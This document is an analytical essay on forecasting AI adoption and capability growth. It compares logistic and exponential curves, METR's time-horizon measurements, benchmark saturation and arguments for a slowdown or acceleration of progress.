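The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish three stages: progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and changes in how people and organizations work. They argue that the last stage takes decades and limits the speed of the whole process. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) puts the usual delay before a technology of this kind raises productivity at up to 20 or 30 years.

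Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline adoption figures. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Yu and colleagues give three more reasons for delay. For many tasks, firms can't rely on AI until it reaches a certain level of accuracy. Firms also have to retrain staff and reorganize, and their profits may fall before they rise. Finally, it can be sensible to wait and see whether other firms run into trouble. Adoption then starts slowly and speeds up as time passes without a disaster, which produces the first half of an S-curve without word of mouth. A serious accident could interrupt this rise.

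AI may spread faster than electric motors did, partly because a firm can rent it over the internet instead of installing machinery. Yu and colleagues found no clear relationship between a company's use of AI and its capital spending, which they suggest is because most companies buy AI as a service. The price of a given level of ability has also been falling, which makes more uses worth paying for. Finally, agents may do some of the reorganizing themselves. Gupta and Kumar argue that an agent can coordinate a whole sequence of tasks, whereas with earlier tools a person had to take over after each task. If they are right, a firm can give an agent a job without redesigning every step.

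The data from 2025 and 2026 support both sides, because the two sides mostly describe different quantities. First use is spreading quickly. The share of American firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to Allen, and workers' use of generative AI grew fastest in the last quarter measured. The share of large businesses using AI rose by about 10 percentage points between February and October 2026. With k at about 0.5, takeover times are under a decade, so it is hard to argue that basic adoption by firms will take several decades.

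The evidence on deeper use fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Most adopters use AI in only a few functions, and few executives see any effect on productivity. Technology companies make up about two-thirds of the S&P 500 companies that have deeply integrated AI. Yu and colleagues count 62% of technology companies as adopters by their strict test, which implies that only about 14% of the other companies qualify. Even Gupta and Kumar, who expect rapid change, write that companies must redesign the work around an agent, including who reviews its output and what happens when it fails.

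However, much of the evidence on depth is from 2025 or early 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since. It shows that deep use had been slow to follow first use, but it doesn't show that this will continue. Repeating the same questions would be a good test of the comparison with electricity. The comparison will look wrong if executives' average use rises from 1.5 hours a week to ten within two or three years, or if most adopters start using AI in more than three functions. It will look right if these measures have barely moved by 2030 even though nearly every firm uses AI.

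### A ceiling that rises with each model

The number of people who have tried AI has a fixed ceiling, the whole population. The ceiling on the share of work done with AI depends on what AI can do, and each new model can raise it. A single logistic curve assumes a constant ceiling, so it can fail to predict that share even if the forecaster has estimated today's ceiling perfectly.

Suppose current models are good enough for 20% of a firm's work, and the firm already uses them for 15%. If k, which represents the firm's own behaviour, is 0.5 per year, the logistic equation gives a growth rate of 0.5 × (1 − 15/20), or 12.5% a year, which falls as use approaches 20%. A forecaster would correctly conclude that use was levelling off at 20%. Then a better model raises the ceiling to 40%. The growth rate rises to 0.5 × (1 − 15/40), or 31% a year, although k has not changed. US oil production departed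 from its fitted curve in the same way when fracking arrived.

A ceiling that rises steadily is harder to notice, because it causes no sudden jump. Let L grow at a rate g that is lower than k, and let x be the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, y/L. Substituting y = xL into the logistic equation gives:

dx/dt = x·(k − g − k·x)

The fraction x therefore settles at 1 − g/k, and from then on y grows at the same rate as the ceiling. With k = 0.5 and g = 0.1, use settles at 80% of whatever is currently possible and keeps growing by about 10% a year. The early part looks like an ordinary S-curve because growth falls from around 50% a year towards 10%. A logistic curve fitted to it would extend that fall to zero, implying a ceiling that does not exist. Growth has to end at some point, because nobody can do more than 100% of the work with AI, but the slowdown can't be used to predict when.

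In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) model each technology as growing logistically towards a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop. The model can reproduce a plateau followed by new growth, as happened with computer chips. When they add investment to the model, high spending can lead to repeated booms and busts, so demand for AI could also fall for a time. They aimed to match broad patterns and did not test forecasts.

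Barr uses a ceiling that rises with measured AI capability, and gives each firm three successive logistic curves, one for each wave of the technology, with separate growth rates and inflection points. This is more realistic than a single curve, but it has many more numbers to estimate, and Barr sets several by assumption. For example, Barr sets the third wave's growth rate 30% below the second's because early tests of AI agents gave modest results, so that number would be out of date if agents improved.

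The Census figures may already show a moving ceiling. With L fixed at 100%, the share of businesses using AI implies a k of about 0.36 per year from November 2025 to late April 2026, and about 0.65 from then until early October. On a single logistic curve, the two values should be the same. Better models are one possible reason for the acceleration. But each value depends on only two surveys, and an error of half a percentage point in one of them would change k noticeably.

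A forecaster can still use a logistic curve for the share of firms that use AI at all, trying both a ceiling close to 100% and a lower one. For the share of work, it is safer to make separate projections for different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, as Way and colleagues did for different growth paths in energy. The accuracy of those projections will depend on the forecasts of AI capability behind them.

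## AI capability: is the curve already bending?

AI capability is a measure of performance, like the brightness of a lamp or the speed of an aircraft. The number of people or firms that could use AI limits its adoption but not its capability.

Performance may still have a ceiling. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how three or four generations of aircraft engines each raised the airspeed record and then reached their limits. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h ever since, because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. A good engineer could have worked out the last engine's limit in advance, but nobody knows how to do that for AI.

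### Steps more often than an S

Management writers of the 1980s applied the S-curve to performance as well as adoption. They argued that progress is slow while engineers master a technology, fast once they have, and slow again near its limits. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this on 14 technologies in four markets. They found that performance more often rose in irregular jumps, separated by long flat stretches, than along a single S-curve.

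Sood, James and colleagues (2012) compared forecasting methods in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. They used the earlier performance records of 25 technologies, including lamps, computer memory and car batteries, to predict the last five years. Their own method, Step And Wait, estimates the size of the next jump in performance and the wait before it. The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, for versions that used only past performance.

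| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 1.22 |
| No change | 1.27 |
| Logistic curve | 1.31 |
| Bass model | 1.32 |
| Gompertz curve | 1.36 |
| Exponential curve | 1.57 |

All the S-curves were less accurate than a forecast of no change, probably because many of the technologies barely improved in the test years. The exponential curve was the least accurate. This is a problem for both sides of the argument about AI, since one side extrapolates an exponential and the other an S-curve.

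But whether progress looks like a series of steps depends partly on the time scale. Sood and colleagues recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year, which can improve only when a company releases a better product. Incandescent lamps went almost 20 years between steps on average, so a five-year forecast of no change was usually right. Magnetic storage improved by about 40% every 15 months, which looks like smooth growth over a few decades. AI companies release better models every few months, so AI has been more like magnetic storage so far.

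### METR's time horizon

The best-known record of AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It gives each model a set of software tasks and compares the model's success with the time skilled people needed for the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The AI itself usually takes much less time than that.

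METR estimates the horizon h by fitting this formula to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^β)

Here d is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, not in calendar time, so it is not evidence about whether progress will level off.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimates from early 2026 that the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days from 2023 on (95% interval of 107 to 161 days).

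### A logistic curve from February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

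They also proposed a model in which a language model's basic ability follows one logistic curve and the gain from training it to reason step by step follows another. Overall capability is roughly the product of the two, so a new component can keep the total growing while an older one levels off. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning, after which growth would need another breakthrough.

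| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Two components, logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential curve | 340 |
| Two components, flexible splines | 512 |
| Two components, exponential | 2,875 |

If the horizons are in minutes, as in METR's data, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and about 18 for METR's. But the comparison strongly favors the logistic curve, which was fitted to minimize errors in the raw horizons, the same errors the table measures, while METR fitted the logarithms. A fit to raw values depends almost entirely on the few most recent models, as Hansen and colleagues' curve for solar power did on the last few years.

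Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, and they had no later data to test the curves on. They wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too. It would therefore be unfair to call them failed forecasters, but they asked for later data to decide between the curves, and some are now available.

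### What happened next

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for the models released on either side of 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes. Doubling these gives a ceiling of roughly 3 to 3.7 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the ceiling. METR published a result for it in December 2025, seven weeks before Ge and colleagues' paper, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed later in February, and METR's corrected estimate for it is 11 hours 59 minutes, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Both intervals are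 very wide, but even their lower ends are above the ceiling.

The two-component model did better, but its forecast was too low even before the point where it predicted a slowdown. Until July 2026, it stayed close to METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, that trend gives about 7 hours in July 2026, which is below the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview.

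In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a new set of tasks, many of them much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the main result as showing that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

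The table compares this with what several methods would have predicted in early 2026. The extrapolations start from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Method | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve (ceiling) | 3–3.7 hours |
| No change from Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | About 18 hours |
| Cotra's median, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | About 34 hours |
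| METR's new tasks | About a working week, or 40 hours |

The logistic curve did worse than assuming no progress. The recent exponential trend came closest, as the latest percentage growth rate did for solar power after 2015. The match may be less close than it looks, because the new tasks differ from the old ones and a working week is a round figure.

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her estimate because growth might have sped up. By March, she thought her forecast was much too low. The outcome is near her 80th percentile, which is reasonable for a single forecast, but she had underestimated AI before.

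METR says it does not fit a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because a ceiling fitted to early data is unstable. That instability is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it does not show that there is no ceiling or justify extending the exponential for years. The record since February supports METR's choice, but only over a short period.

### How far to trust the long horizons

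METR warned in May that estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A METR research note explains that about 230 tasks had to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. A few long tasks therefore have a large effect on the estimates for the best models.

Other reasonable analysis choices in the note shorten Opus 4.6's horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts it from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Ignoring the model's occasional failures on very short tasks cuts it to about 9 hours, because those failures flatten the fitted curve and lengthen the horizon. The human times are noisy too. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, and the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models'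 horizons by around 30%, although anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction remains possible.

Most of these corrections lower the estimates, especially for recent models, so METR's chart may be somewhat too steep at the end. But growth is so fast that this matters little for the trend. A 40% overestimate, which public tasks may have caused, equals about three months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days, and is too small to make a plateau at 3.7 hours look like growth to 12 hours.

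Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty generally rises in step with the logarithm of human time, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

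This could explain part of the speed-up after 2023, when the best models were passing through the easy stretch, but not the growth that followed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from about one hour to five in nine months, doubling about every four months. These horizons are well above the easy stretch.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, but they see no reason why the same relationship should hold for tasks longer than those in METR's original set. Even if AI improves steadily, the horizon will grow more slowly if the step from one-week to one-month tasks is unusually hard, and rise sharply if it is unusually easy.

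Whether the curve is bending depends on how ability is measured, because ability has no natural unit like the number of adopters. The same progress is exponential in hours and a straight line in the logarithm of hours, which Nguyen and Fithian's estimates suggest is closer to difficulty for AI. An inflection point on one scale may not appear on the other, so a forecast that "AI progress will slow" can't be right or wrong until the forecaster chooses a scale.

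### Tests that have to flatten

Most AI tests give a score out of 100%, and such a score has to level off even if ability doesn't. METR's formula shows how. The odds of success on a task of length d are:

P/(1 − P) = (h/d)^β

If the horizon h grows exponentially at rate g, these odds grow exponentially at rate βg. Success on tasks of any fixed length therefore follows a logistic curve over time, with k = βg and a ceiling of 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relationship to contrast the two measures. It assumes the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, so β is about 0.86.

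| 50% time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 16 hours | 92% |
| 64 hours | 97% |

The horizon quadruples from each row to the next, but the score rises by 27 points, then 15, then 6. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that AI progress was slowing.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, rose through most of their range in 2026. When the test came out in March, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

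On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, the odds of success rose more than 230-fold in eight months. The same growth again would bring the score to about 99.8%, a gain less than half as large as the first in percentage points. A logistic curve would forecast this score well, but it would be a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. Researchers need a harder test to track further progress, as METR did when its tasks became too short.

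### How long does an unexplained trend last?

Alexander proposes that, without other information, we should expect a trend nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. If AI's current trend began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, so the rule predicts about seven more years. Alexander puts the chance that it lasts less than two more years at 22%.

That figure follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let f be the fraction of its life that has passed, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The whole life is then 7/f years. It is less than nine years if f is above 7/9, which has a probability of 1 − 7/9, or 22%. In general, the chance that a trend of age a ends within x years is:

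1 − a/(a + x)

This equals one half when x = a, so the median is seven more years. The average is infinite under this assumption, so it is not useful here.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Assumed start | Age in 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, the earliest date Alexander mentions | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| 2023, when growth sped up | 3 years | 40% |
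| 2024, with the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander applies the rule to any change in a trend's shape, whether the trend speeds up or slows down. By that standard, METR's trend arguably changed around 2023, which would make the lower rows the right ones.

Past cases are weak evidence on whether the rule works. In 2015, when rapid solar growth was about 20 years old, the rule would have given a one-in-three chance of it ending by 2025, and growth continued. At the end of 2012, when 3D television was about two years old, the rule would have given the same chance of its growth ending within a year, and growth almost stopped. Both outcomes are compatible with the rule, and both cases are famous because of how they turned out. METR's trend has continued through 2026, but this is also weak evidence because the rule gave it only a small chance of ending so soon.

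The rule's assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. If someone applied the rule every year to a trend that lasted 30 years, the median forecast of the time remaining would be too short for the first 15 years and too long for the last 15. These errors balance out only if people apply the rule equally often throughout the trend. In practice, they ask how long a trend will last once it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life.

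Still, the rule is a reasonable reply to someone who argues that this exponential is about to end because every exponential must. Alexander agrees that the rule is a poor substitute for knowing what drives the trend.

### The case for a slowdown

AI progress has depended on rapidly growing computing power, and money, chips and electricity limit how long that growth can continue. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the other 54%. Assuming those shares hold, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 180 days if the growth rate of computing power halved, and to about 285 days if computing power stopped growing. Either slowdown would be visible, but even the larger one would be far from a plateau. The effect could be larger, because researchers also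 use computing power to discover better algorithms.

A more specific argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, attributes the recent pace of about tenfold growth a year to this kind of training. At first the training used a tiny share of companies' computing power, so they could expand it much faster than their total computing power. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The essay therefore predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown has not come yet, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, but it could still come in 2027.

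Data may limit progress more in some fields than in others. A computer can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, but nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of METR's new tests of judgement. In one, AI models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

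Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

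A gap of that size does not by itself mean that progress is slowing, because two curves can be far apart and rise equally fast. METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that horizons in different fields could differ by several orders of magnitude. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, METR's chart will be a poor guide to the work that matters most to employers. But four months of data from one company is weak evidence, and the extrapolations were converted from a general index of AI ability, not taken from METR's own measurements.

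### The case for faster growth

AI now does part of the research that improves AI, so progress could speed up further progress. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more on such a task, but a computer can check whether a program runs faster, and the result may not apply to research that is harder to check. Newsroom America mentions a broader, heavily redacted METR study, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

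How far this can go depends on whether the slow parts of research hold back the fast ones. Suppose research has two equally important parts, one that is easy to check and one that needs judgement, with speeds a and b. Economists often combine such parts like this:

R = (½·a^ρ + ½·b^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is the overall speed, and σ measures how easily more of one part can make up for less of the other. At σ = 0, the slower part determines R. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a main value of σ = 0.61, from a model by Epoch AI, and considers values from 0 to 0.83.

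With σ = 0.61, making the checkable part of research ten times faster makes research overall only 2.1 times faster. Even if that part became infinitely fast, research would be just under three times faster. On these assumptions, AI that is excellent at code but very poor at judgement would accelerate progress for a while, and then the acceleration would stop. If AI also gets better at judgement, b rises too and the limit disappears.

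So far METR's chart shows neither a slowdown nor a clear acceleration. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is shorter than the earlier estimate of 131 days but within that estimate's 95% interval. If that pace continues, the horizon will reach about 500 hours, or 12 working weeks, by the end of 2027. If growth instead falls to the rate that better algorithms alone would sustain, the horizon will reach only about 100 hours by then. METR should be able to distinguish these outcomes despite its wide margins of error, if it can find enough people willing to spend weeks on a test task.
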